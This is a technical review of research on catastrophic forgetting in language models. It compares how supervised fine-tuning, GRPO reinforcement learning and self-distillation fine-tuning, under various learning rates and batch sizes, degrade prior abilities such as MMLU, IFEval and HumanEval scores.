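# When Reinforcement Learning Degrades a Language Model's Prior Abilities as Much as Supervised Fine-Tuning

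## The claim that reinforcement learning forgets less

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something new makes it lose abilities it already had. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in the small networks of the time. The problem has come back with large language models because developers train them in stages. They first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, decline harmful requests, solve mathematics problems or call other software. Any of these later stages can damage abilities the model learned in an earlier one.

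Most of a language model's later training uses one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In 2025, research groups at MIT and Princeton compared the methods and found that RL left earlier abilities nearly intact in cases where SFT badly damaged them. Researchers have since found a fair number of exceptions.

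### How each method changes a model

A language model gives every possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* a probability, written π(*y*|*x*). Seen this way, the model is a policy. Training changes the probabilities by pushing down a number, the loss. For SFT, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

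Here *D* is the set of training prompts, π_β is whatever produced the example answers (people, say, or a stronger model), and 𝔼 is the average. The loss on an example answer is zero if the model already gives it probability 1, and grows large as that probability approaches zero. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest towards answers it would almost never have written itself.

The usual form of RL for language models, the policy gradient, has a loss that looks almost the same:

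$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The answers now come from π, the model being trained. Each answer also has a weight *A*, its advantage, which is positive if the answer scored better than the alternatives and negative if it scored worse. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. When an automatic checker scores the answers for correctness, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, researchers call the method RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

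Most of the experiments on forgetting use one algorithm of this family, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of *G* answers to the same prompt, scores them *r*₁ to *r*_G, and computes each advantage from the group itself:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the mean of the group's scores and *s* is their standard deviation. If the model writes five answers and two are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt doesn't change the model.

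Ordinary RL trains a model on answers sampled from the model as it currently is, which are called on-policy. Ordinary SFT uses off-policy answers, which come from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. In practice, RL can only strengthen answers the model already produces occasionally, whereas SFT can move the model towards answers it would never have given.

To say how far training has moved a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

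$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions *p* and *q* is zero when they are identical, and it generally changes when *p* and *q* swap places. Models that are equally accurate on a task can differ in their divergence from the original model. For example, the original model might give probability 0.6 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to a correct answer and 0.1 to a rarer wording of the same correct answer. A trained model that gives 0.75 to the common correct wording and 0.25 to the rarer one has a divergence of 0.92 from the original. A trained model that always uses the rarer wording has a divergence of 2.30, although both models are always right. Developers who want to limit this divergence can add a KL penalty to the RL objective, a term that penalizes divergence from the original model on the training prompts.

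In these experiments, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the new task, and the drop is the average fall in accuracy on tests of prior abilities, meaning things the model could do before this training run. Both are in percentage points. If a model goes from 40% to 60% on the new task, from 70% to 64% on one older test, and from 50% to 48% on another, the gain is 20 and the drop is 4. A negative drop means that the older abilities improved on average. Because the drop is an average, an improvement on one test can offset a large loss on another. A model that falls from 70% to 50% on the first older test and rises from 50% to 62% on the second also has a drop of 4.

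### The experiments at MIT and Princeton

Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT on mathematics, they sampled up to 16 answers per problem from DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, and kept one that reached the right result. The chemistry answers came from GPT-4o. For RL, they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, with 64 answers per prompt and a reward of 1 or 0. They used no KL penalty, which would have held the model near its starting point and made it impossible to tell whether RL does so by itself.

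They tested prior abilities on six standard benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks. These include MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit) and HumanEval (short programming exercises).

The researchers trained dozens of models under different settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the older tests. A single run of each method would have proved little, since a run that barely learns will also barely forget. For each method, the best runs form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other run does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. Comparing the two frontiers is fairer than comparing two single runs, but the search was uneven, since the values they list combine to 80 possible settings for SFT and 10 for RL.

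The RL frontier was almost flat, with accuracy on the older tests hardly changing as accuracy on the new task rose. The SFT frontier sloped down, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on the older tests. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept the older abilities at modest gains, then lost them quickly as it neared its best new-task accuracy. The group repeated the chemistry SFT runs on larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found the same trade-off. They also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change in how the paragraphs relate to one another. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task.

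These language-model results are curves. For exact drops the better source is the Princeton group. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on IFEval, on MMLU and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine given numbers into a target. After training on one of these they tested the model on the other two, on a mathematics benchmark and on two safety benchmarks. The SFT answers came from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the group kept only the correct ones. For RL they ran GRPO with five answers per prompt and a light KL penalty. The two larger models gave these results:

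| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

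GRPO's largest drop is smaller than SFT's smallest. The two small models follow the same pattern, with SFT drops of 6.2 to 29.5 points and GRPO drops of at most 1.6 points. RL's retention advantage is this smaller drop at a similar gain.

Some rows are better evidence for it than others. On IFEval, SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO with both models, so some of its extra drop may come from learning more. On MMLU, the gains are close but the drops differ widely, so those two rows are the clearest evidence. The difference looks largest on Countdown, but *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) left that task out when repeating these experiments because its released SFT answers contain no reasoning. The SFT model may have learned to give an equation without reasoning first, while the RL model continued to reason. Chen and colleagues also measured how often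 the 8B Llama model's replies in open conversation beat those of GPT-4. The figure was 41.6% before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on it. The drop to zero more likely means that the model stopped replying in a normal form than that it lost everything it knew.

Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and found that whether RL forgets less than SFT depends on the shape of the model. The textbook expectation is that RL forgets faster because, in terms of KL divergence, SFT pushes the model to cover everything in the target distribution, while RL lets it settle on one part. This held when the model was a single bell curve: at a gain of 0.9 in overlap with the new task, the SFT objective lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve and the RL objective lost 0.70. When the model started with two bell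 curves, the RL objective moved the spare one to the new task and left the old one largely alone, while the SFT objective lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old curve. They argue that a real language model, with its many separate skills, resembles the second case. In their experiments on real models, they traced the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, and not to the KL penalty or the way GRPO computes advantages.

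Other researchers have also seen small losses from RL. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines pairs of models in which the second is an RL-trained descendant of a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, and reports negligible losses on IFEval. The result covers RL alone and only one ability, but the researchers had hoped to find a loss they could repair.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

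Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single quantity that would predict the drop under any training method. Doing this search with language models would have taken too much compute, so they built a toy problem, ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, then trained it further on parity only and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell. RL rewarded any answer with the correct parity. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used the labels 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Including checkpoints from the middle of training, they had about 500 results per method.

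When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured on the new task, the points for RL and both kinds of SFT fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Changes in the network's weights (0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure) and internal activations (0.52 to 0.55) were much weaker predictors. They proposed as a law that forgetting follows the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, and that the training method matters only through that divergence. In the language models, the same fit had an R² of 0.71. They attributed the difference to noise in the estimates, though Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in their own runs.

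The law would explain RL's retention advantage if RL kept the divergence small, and there is an argument that it does. If we sample answers from a model and discard the wrong ones, the remaining distribution is the closest to the original, in KL terms, that is always right. In the three-answer example above, it is the 0.75 to 0.25 split. Each policy-gradient step with a 1-or-0 reward moves the model towards the distribution left by filtering its current answers this way, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated steps end at the always-correct policy nearest to the starting point. SFT ends at the distribution of its example answers, however far that is from the starting point. The proof requires the set of policies that the model can represent to have a simple geometric form, which neural networks in general lack, so for real models it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

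If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT on the right labels should do as well as RL. The group tested this in ParityMNIST, where they could calculate, for every picture, the always-correct label distribution closest to the original network's own. This distribution keeps the network's relative probabilities for the five correct digits. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did, so SFT does not have to forget more. Its usual losses come from the particular answers used for training.

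However, that result comes from a toy model, and the closest experiment on a language model turned out much worse. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers sampled from the original model itself, which is the same filter that yields the ideal labels. Llama-3.2-1B trained this way on MMLU had a drop of 34.6 points, against 0.3 for GRPO, and its divergence from the original was 39.3, against 4.1. This does not refute the law, because five samples per prompt give only a rough estimate of a distribution and the learning rate (the size of each training step) was high. It does show that training on labels close to the original model is not enough to keep the trained model close to it.

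*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains how SFT can damage a model even when every example answer is correct. In the paper's theoretical setup, each prompt calls for one of two classes of answer, and each class contains several tokens that mean the same thing, such as "4" and "four". The teacher that supplies the example answers always picks a token from the correct class, but chooses some wordings more often than others. A token's score is the sum of a semantic part shared by its class and a style part of its own, and the model outputs the token with the highest score.

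On the semantic part, RL and SFT push in the same direction for a given prompt, and RL's step is SFT's step multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the correct class. They differ on the style part. RL rewards every correct wording equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them never develops one. SFT copies the teacher's preferences and ties them to features typical of the new task's prompts, including features irrelevant to the right answer. If the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than in the other, the preferred token of that class can gain enough score to outrank the correct class on borderline prompts. The model then gives wrong answers on the old task, although it never saw a wrong example. Liang and colleagues prove that, from a checkpoint that had mastered the old task, SFT's error is strictly positive during part of training while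 RL's stays exactly zero. The proof assumes exact gradients, averaged over all prompts, and a starting model with no stylistic preferences, whereas every real language model has some.

### Three kinds of exception

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, write that the claim has become a rule of thumb that developers can train a model on a new domain with RL and release it without worrying about what else it has lost. Three kinds of evidence count against this rule, and they do not all contradict the same claim.

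RL may lose as much as SFT in a direct comparison, which trains the same starting model by both methods and measures both results on the same tests of prior abilities. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct comparison in which RL lost less. The experiment trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text, on five recent tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts, and then tested the models on eleven outside benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 59.50 to 44.89 after SFT, a drop of 14.6 points, and to 53.09 after GRPO, an RL method, a drop of 6.4 points. The two methods had learned the new tasks about equally well, with an average accuracy straight after each task of 62.8% for SFT and 59.3% for GRPO.

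On average, RL still lost less than half as much as SFT, but it lost more on some individual tests. On DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.16 before training, 66.12 after SFT and 43.30 after GRPO, so RL lost about 25 points and SFT lost about two. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, RL again lost about 25 points and SFT five.

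Only this design can show that RL forgets as much as SFT, and only if the two methods produce similar gains, because a method that learns less tends to forget less. The result can't settle the question for other settings, since each method is tested with one set of training choices, and a different choice for either might change which one forgets more.

Better training settings for SFT can also close the gap. Joshi and colleagues reran the Princeton experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU, which had produced the most dramatic result against SFT. With settings close to the original ones, SFT gained 9.34 points on MMLU and lost 33.00 on the older tests. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.13 points on MMLU and 0.55 on the older tests. In the same rerun, GRPO gained 11.95 points on MMLU and lost 1.22 on the older tests.

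That is strong evidence that SFT's large losses are avoidable, which fits the ideal-label result in the toy experiment. It isn't evidence that RL forgets much, because RL dropped by barely more than a point in the same experiment. The gap between SFT and RL also doesn't always close. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Joshi and colleagues' better SFT run gained 6.23 points on MMLU and lost 2.72, while GRPO gained 8.65 and lost 0.09.

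The remaining evidence shows that RL alone can make an ability worse. Kumar and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-VL models of three sizes, each on a single new domain. Scores on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell by as much as 67% of their original value. The average over all benchmarks stayed flat because science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs. Kumar and colleagues propose reporting the mean change over the *k* worst-hit benchmarks, for every *k* from one up to the full set. This measure ranges from the single worst loss at *k* = 1 to the usual average when all benchmarks are included.

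Findings like these refute the idea that RL is harmless, but they cannot show that it causes as much forgetting as SFT, because SFT on the same data might have done worse. Kumar and colleagues report one SFT result, a worst loss of 78.8%, which is larger than any they report for RL. They also found that RL caused little forgetting in four text-only models, so the collapse may be related to images. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of what models lose in later training, reports similarly uneven but smaller losses in preliminary GRPO runs on legal text. The average loss was about 4%, less than with plain SFT, but the Llama model lost noticeably more in following instructions and keeping to a required format.

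A loss of ability after RL is evidence about whether RL forgets less only if someone has also trained the same model with SFT and measured the same ability. A developer who has already chosen RL doesn't need that comparison, because the loss itself is enough warning.

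## Learning rate and batch size

Joshi and colleagues eliminated SFT's 33-point drop on MMLU by changing only the learning rate and batch size. They kept the same model, example answers and number of passes through those answers. If these two settings alone can determine whether SFT causes heavy forgetting or almost none, a comparison of SFT with RL means little unless the settings are chosen well for both methods.

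### What the settings control

During training, an optimizer uses a batch of examples to compute the direction in which to change the model's weights. It moves the weights a short way in that direction and goes on to the next batch:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,u_t$$

θ_t stands for the weights after *t* steps, *u_t* for the update direction and η for the learning rate. Training on *n* examples for *E* epochs with batches of *B* examples takes *T* = *En*/*B* steps, so halving the batch size doubles the number of steps. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales *u_t* so that its entries are rarely much larger than 1. The learning rate therefore roughly caps how far any weight can move in one step, and η × *T* roughly caps how far it can move over the whole run.

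Two SFT runs by Joshi and colleagues had similar caps but very different results. Both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs on 4,046 examples of tool use, in which the model must pick the right software call and fill in its arguments. The first run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, for about 126 steps and a cap of 0.0063. The second used 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, for about 506 steps and a cap of 0.0051. The second run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one question on a 97-question test, but retained 9.27 points more on six tests of prior abilities. Most of that difference came from IFEval and HumanEval. The IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 40.1% in the first run and 69.9% in the second, while the HumanEval score fell from 64.0% to 47.4% in the first and 61.2% in the second. The MMLU score hardly changed in either run.

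### Why large steps do more damage

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared SFT runs at the same training loss, so that no run could look better just because it had learned less. They trained four 1-billion-parameter models on a set of assistant dialogues, at a range of constant learning rates, and tracked their scores on six tests of general ability. Ability declined in every run, and at any given training loss it had declined more in the runs with higher learning rates.

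The group also measured how far the models' internal representations had turned. They took the main directions along which a model's activations vary, before and after training, and averaged the angles between the two sets. At equal loss, higher learning rates again gave larger angles. To see why, they measured the angle and the loss at points partway along each of the first 100 steps. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, while the loss fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The last part of a long step therefore turned the representations about as much as the first part did, but lowered the loss much less.

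For example, suppose a step of length α turns the representations by α and lowers the loss by 2α − α². A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.36, so the representations turn 0.56 units per unit of loss removed. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 1, so they turn 1 unit per unit of loss removed. A model trained with the longer steps would therefore turn its representations almost twice as far to reach the same loss. As steps get shorter, the turning per unit of loss removed approaches 0.5 but can't go lower, so beyond some point smaller steps only make training longer.

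In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6 million parameters on English, then trained them on Spanish until each reached the same loss. Lower learning rates preserved more English up to a point. Beyond that point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed and preserved no more. Replay, which mixes text like the original training data into the new data, allowed high learning rates with little forgetting. A low learning rate can't prevent forgetting in a model that has almost no spare capacity. When they had pretrained a small model on enough text to reach that state, it could learn Spanish only by losing English.

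The learning rate used in pretraining matters too. Marek and colleagues found that models pretrained at higher rates forgot less afterwards. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues suggest that this moves the model into a sharper region of the loss, where a small change in the weights changes the loss a lot. Later fine-tuning at a given rate then does more damage, so SFT settings that are harmless for one model could severely damage another.

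The learning rate also affects how quickly the model's answers move away from the original ones. In SFT runs in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a higher learning rate raised the KL divergence from the original model faster. The lower rate would have reached the same level with more steps. General answer quality, as scored by a separate model, fell significantly. Stopping a high-rate run early may not avoid this, because Joshi and colleagues found that heavy forgetting starts early in training. Rofin and colleagues likewise saw the runs separate within the first steps.

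### Small learning rates in specialist training

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested the effect on the kind of job developers often use SFT for, teaching a model a specialist subject it handles badly. Their main example is MedCalc, a set of medical calculations based on short patient notes. General ability is the average of IFEval, the mathematics test GSM8K and HumanEval. All figures are percentages:

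| Model | MedCalc at 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General at 10⁻⁶ | General at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.47 | 54.59 | 62.02 | 33.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.84 | 57.82 | 78.37 | 54.25 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.87 | 55.07 | 67.34 | 26.55 |

On average, the higher learning rate raised medical accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. A developer who looked only at the medical score would choose the higher rate for two of the three models. The third, Gemma, scored lower on both measures at the higher rate.

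Lin and colleagues also tried five remedies for forgetting at the higher rate, including averaging the trained model with the original and giving less weight to words to which the model assigned low probability. None matched the general ability of plain SFT at the lower rate, which scored 69.2%. Model averaging came closest at 64.4%, but its medical accuracy was only 40.1%.

They derive a bound that fits these results. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new data, the worsening on the old data, *F*, satisfies

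$$F \;\le\; k_1\,\Delta + k_2\,\Delta^2\,\lambda$$

where λ is the effective size of a step and *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the model and the data. Both changes are in the number of bits the model would need to encode the data, which falls as its predictions improve. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first alone, so the bound never guarantees zero forgetting. It is also only an upper limit, and a large step need not do all the damage it allows.

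A second result is that the largest safe step shrinks as the example answers contain more words to which the model assigns low probability. This may explain an exception in the paper's own data, where a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶ for training models to label shopping results without written reasoning.

No single learning rate is safe for every model and task. Lin and colleagues' models did badly at 5 × 10⁻⁶, while a 7-billion-parameter model that Joshi and colleagues trained on chemistry at 3 × 10⁻⁵ lost 1.4 points. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so a developer has to find a suitable rate for each task. Lin and colleagues note that many reports of severe forgetting, including that of Shenfeld and colleagues, used relatively large learning rates. They tested only SFT, so their results don't show how RL would have done.

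### Choosing a run by gain alone

Joshi and colleagues focused their study on the choice of settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 14-billion-parameter version on three new tasks: multiple-choice chemistry, which they call Science; the tool-use task above; and questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers.

They measured prior abilities in nine categories: writing code, following instructions, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resisting attempts to get around safety training, and refusing harmful requests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they ran SFT with seven learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and three batch sizes, using three random seeds for each of the 21 combinations.

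The usual way to pick among such runs is to take the one with the highest accuracy on held-out questions from the new task. Joshi and colleagues compared this with a rule that also counts the nine older abilities:

$$U = \text{gain} - \text{drop}$$

They also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Idan Shenfeld and other researchers proposed in 2026. For Science, the two rules picked runs with these results:

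| Method | Rule | Gain | Drop | Gain minus drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | gain minus drop | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| SFT | gain only | 36.8 | 8.5 | 28.3 |
| SDFT | gain minus drop | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| SDFT | gain only | 38.3 | 6.4 | 31.9 |

Choosing SFT's settings by gain alone raised the chemistry score by 2.2 points, or about nine more correct answers on the 407 test questions, but lowered the score on everything else by 7.1 points. SDFT is ahead by 3.6 points in the last column when each method uses its highest-gain setting, but by only 0.6 points when each uses its best overall setting, which is less than the variation between seeds.

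Choosing the setting with the largest gain on the new task is unreliable because many settings have nearly the same gain. On Science and tool use, settings within 3 points of the best gain included some with catastrophic drops, which the group defines as more than 12 points. The Science validation set had only 100 questions, so one answer changes a run's score by a full point. Chance can easily determine which of these settings scores highest, and the new-task score doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten.

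Joshi and colleagues also tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none of these training statistics clearly separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from the ones that didn't, so the developer has to test the older abilities. This can be done with fairly few tests, since testing three of the nine categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals) led to the same choices as testing all nine. A search that started with the smallest batches and adjusted the learning rate needed four settings instead of 21. It found the best setting on two tasks and, on the bar exam, a setting 2.72 points worse than the best.

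Their rule can select a setting with large losses in individual categories, because it gives one point of gain the same weight as one point of average drop. With nine categories, one point of average drop can be nine points lost in a single category. On the bar exam, the rule selected an SFT run with a gain of 23.3 points and an average drop of 9.9. In that run, mathematics fell from 72.3% to 52.9% and instruction following from 73.3% to 50.4%. A developer who needs the model to do mathematics would be unlikely to consider this the best setting.

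### An on-policy method that is not RL

SDFT learns from example answers, as SFT does, but trains on answers the model writes itself. A second copy of the model, the teacher, sees the example answer in its prompt. The model being trained, π, doesn't see it. It writes an answer ŷ, and at each word training pulls its predictions towards those of the teacher, π_T:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

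The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the trained model's weights. SDFT is on-policy but has no reward, so it isn't RL. Researchers can use it to test whether on-policy answers are enough to prevent forgetting, which is how Chen and colleagues explained RL's retention advantage.

They aren't enough when the learning rate is high. At 10⁻⁴, the highest rate in Joshi and colleagues' search, scores across the three tasks and both methods fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice and similar tests. This suggests the models lost some of their ability to produce a proper answer but kept much of the knowledge behind it.

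SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT before its drop in prior abilities became catastrophic, and its worst drops on tool use and the bar exam were smaller. This helps a developer who can't afford a long search, though each SDFT run costs about 1.3 times as much as an SFT run once testing is included.

On the bar exam, SDFT did better than SFT even after careful tuning. It gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on prior abilities, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Among runs that lost at most 3 points, the best SDFT run gained 18.5 points and the best SFT run gained 7.3. SDFT also did better with the 14-billion-parameter model, gaining 24.6 points and losing 3.0, while SFT gained 19.9 and lost 5.3. Many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gains for both methods reflect recall as well as legal reasoning. On tool use, the two methods were nearly level.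 Both gained 28.5 points, while SFT lost 2.8 and SDFT lost 2.1.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report less favorable results for SDFT. They compared it with SFT at the same learning rate on each of four models. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on tool use, SDFT gained 8.3 points on that task and lost 4.5 on prior abilities, while SFT gained 7.2 and lost 2.8. Nearly all of SDFT's extra loss was in instruction following, which fell from 40.8% to 17.1%.

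The other three models kept more of their older abilities with SDFT than with SFT, but they also learned less. After training on recent news, for example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 10.3% of the news questions correctly with SDFT and 36.8% with SFT. A model that starts with almost no knowledge of a subject writes mostly wrong answers about it, so the teacher has to correct text that was wrong from the start. RL has a similar problem because it can't reward a correct answer that the model never writes.

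### Retuned SFT and GRPO

Joshi and colleagues compared retuned SFT with actual RL in four settings taken from Chen and colleagues' experiments. The standard settings below are Joshi and colleagues' own reruns of SFT at the learning rates in the released training script, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the larger model and 10⁻⁴ for the smaller. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop:

| Model and new task | SFT, standard settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
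|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.34 / 33.00 | 12.13 / −0.55 | 11.95 / 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.56 / 25.92 | 18.16 / 1.60 | 21.39 / 1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.32 / 24.00 | 6.23 / 2.72 | 8.65 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.25 / 20.77 | 24.61 / 3.88 | 21.60 / 0.26 |

Retuning removed most of SFT's drop in every row, but SFT fully matched GRPO only in the first row. Even that match is approximate, because GRPO's gain varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. On the small model, GRPO still forgot less than SFT, by 2.6 points on MMLU and 3.6 on IFEval, compared with more than 20 under the original settings.

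The second row best compares the methods themselves, because retuned SFT and GRPO happened to use the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the same nominal batch size, 32. Their drops were 1.60 and 1.97, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds, though GRPO learned about three points more. The standard SFT runs used a learning rate 10 times GRPO's on the larger model and 20 times on the smaller, so they differ from GRPO in step size as well as method.

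Chen and colleagues' paper gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ as the learning rate for their larger models, a tenth of the rate in the released script. Joshi and colleagues got losses similar to the published ones at the script's rate and very small losses at 5 × 10⁻⁶ on IFEval, so the published SFT runs probably used the higher rate.

All four rows are direct comparisons, but only SFT had its settings tuned for retention. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO at a single learning rate. A better rate might have raised GRPO's gain or lowered its drop, and they leave tuning RL for later work.

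### When a small learning rate is not enough

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, with less promising results. They trained models by SFT on the models' own correct answers at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, for two epochs and for ten. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but even after ten epochs its new-task accuracy remained below that of the higher rate.

Part of the disagreement may come from batch size. Chen and colleagues report using batches of 64 or 128 for all their training, depending on the task. Joshi and colleagues cut the batch to 16 when they lowered the learning rate on the 1-billion-parameter model, which gives eight times as many steps per epoch as a batch of 128. They also trained on a stronger model's answers, from which a model may learn more than from its own. In their full search, smaller batches generally gave an equal or larger gain at low learning rates without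 increasing the drop.

Chen and colleagues' simulation with bell curves has a similar limit, because every run stopped after 1,000 steps. The SFT objective destroyed the old curve at a high learning rate and failed to reach the new one at a rate 15 times lower. By Marek and colleagues' rule that a lower learning rate requires more steps, the slow run might just have needed longer. The RL objective did reach the new curve at the same low rate within 1,000 steps, so in this toy problem it learned faster than SFT at that rate.

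Still, more steps don't always close the gap. Joshi and colleagues tried a third epoch at low learning rates on Science, but the gain stayed below that from two epochs at a higher rate. On the bar exam, SFT reached its best result only with a drop of almost 10 points. The trade-off Chen and colleagues describe does occur on some tasks, though it is much milder than their main results suggest.

Lowering the learning rate can even make a prior ability degrade more. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one epoch, its IFEval score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% with a rate of 10⁻⁵.

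This is probably because the run at the lower learning rate stopped after one epoch, before the model had recovered. Ren and colleagues found that many abilities outside mathematics first got worse during this kind of training and then recovered. Early on, the models wrote very long answers and kept trying approaches that didn't work. Later their answers became shorter and better. After eight epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the IFEval score was 68.9%, higher than before training.

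Too much training also did harm. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics. Evaluating a model after one short run on long reasoning data can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how SFT affects other abilities, and lowering the learning rate without adding steps can increase the error. These were SFT runs on a model without instruction training, so they don't directly show how RL would compare.

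### RL at high learning rates

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model by RL at several learning rates and measured its prior abilities at each. The nearest is the search by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which accuracy on tests of prior abilities hardly changed along the RL frontier. But that frontier excludes badly tuned RL runs, which are the right comparison for the badly tuned SFT runs that made SFT look so destructive.

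RL may cause more forgetting at higher learning rates. The SDFT results show that a model can forget catastrophically even while training on answers it has just written. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changed the weights far more than RL in every layer, and proposes that this is why SFT erases what a model has learned through RL. The paper adds that this pattern might reverse if RL made the larger changes, and raising the learning rate is the simplest way to make RL's changes larger.

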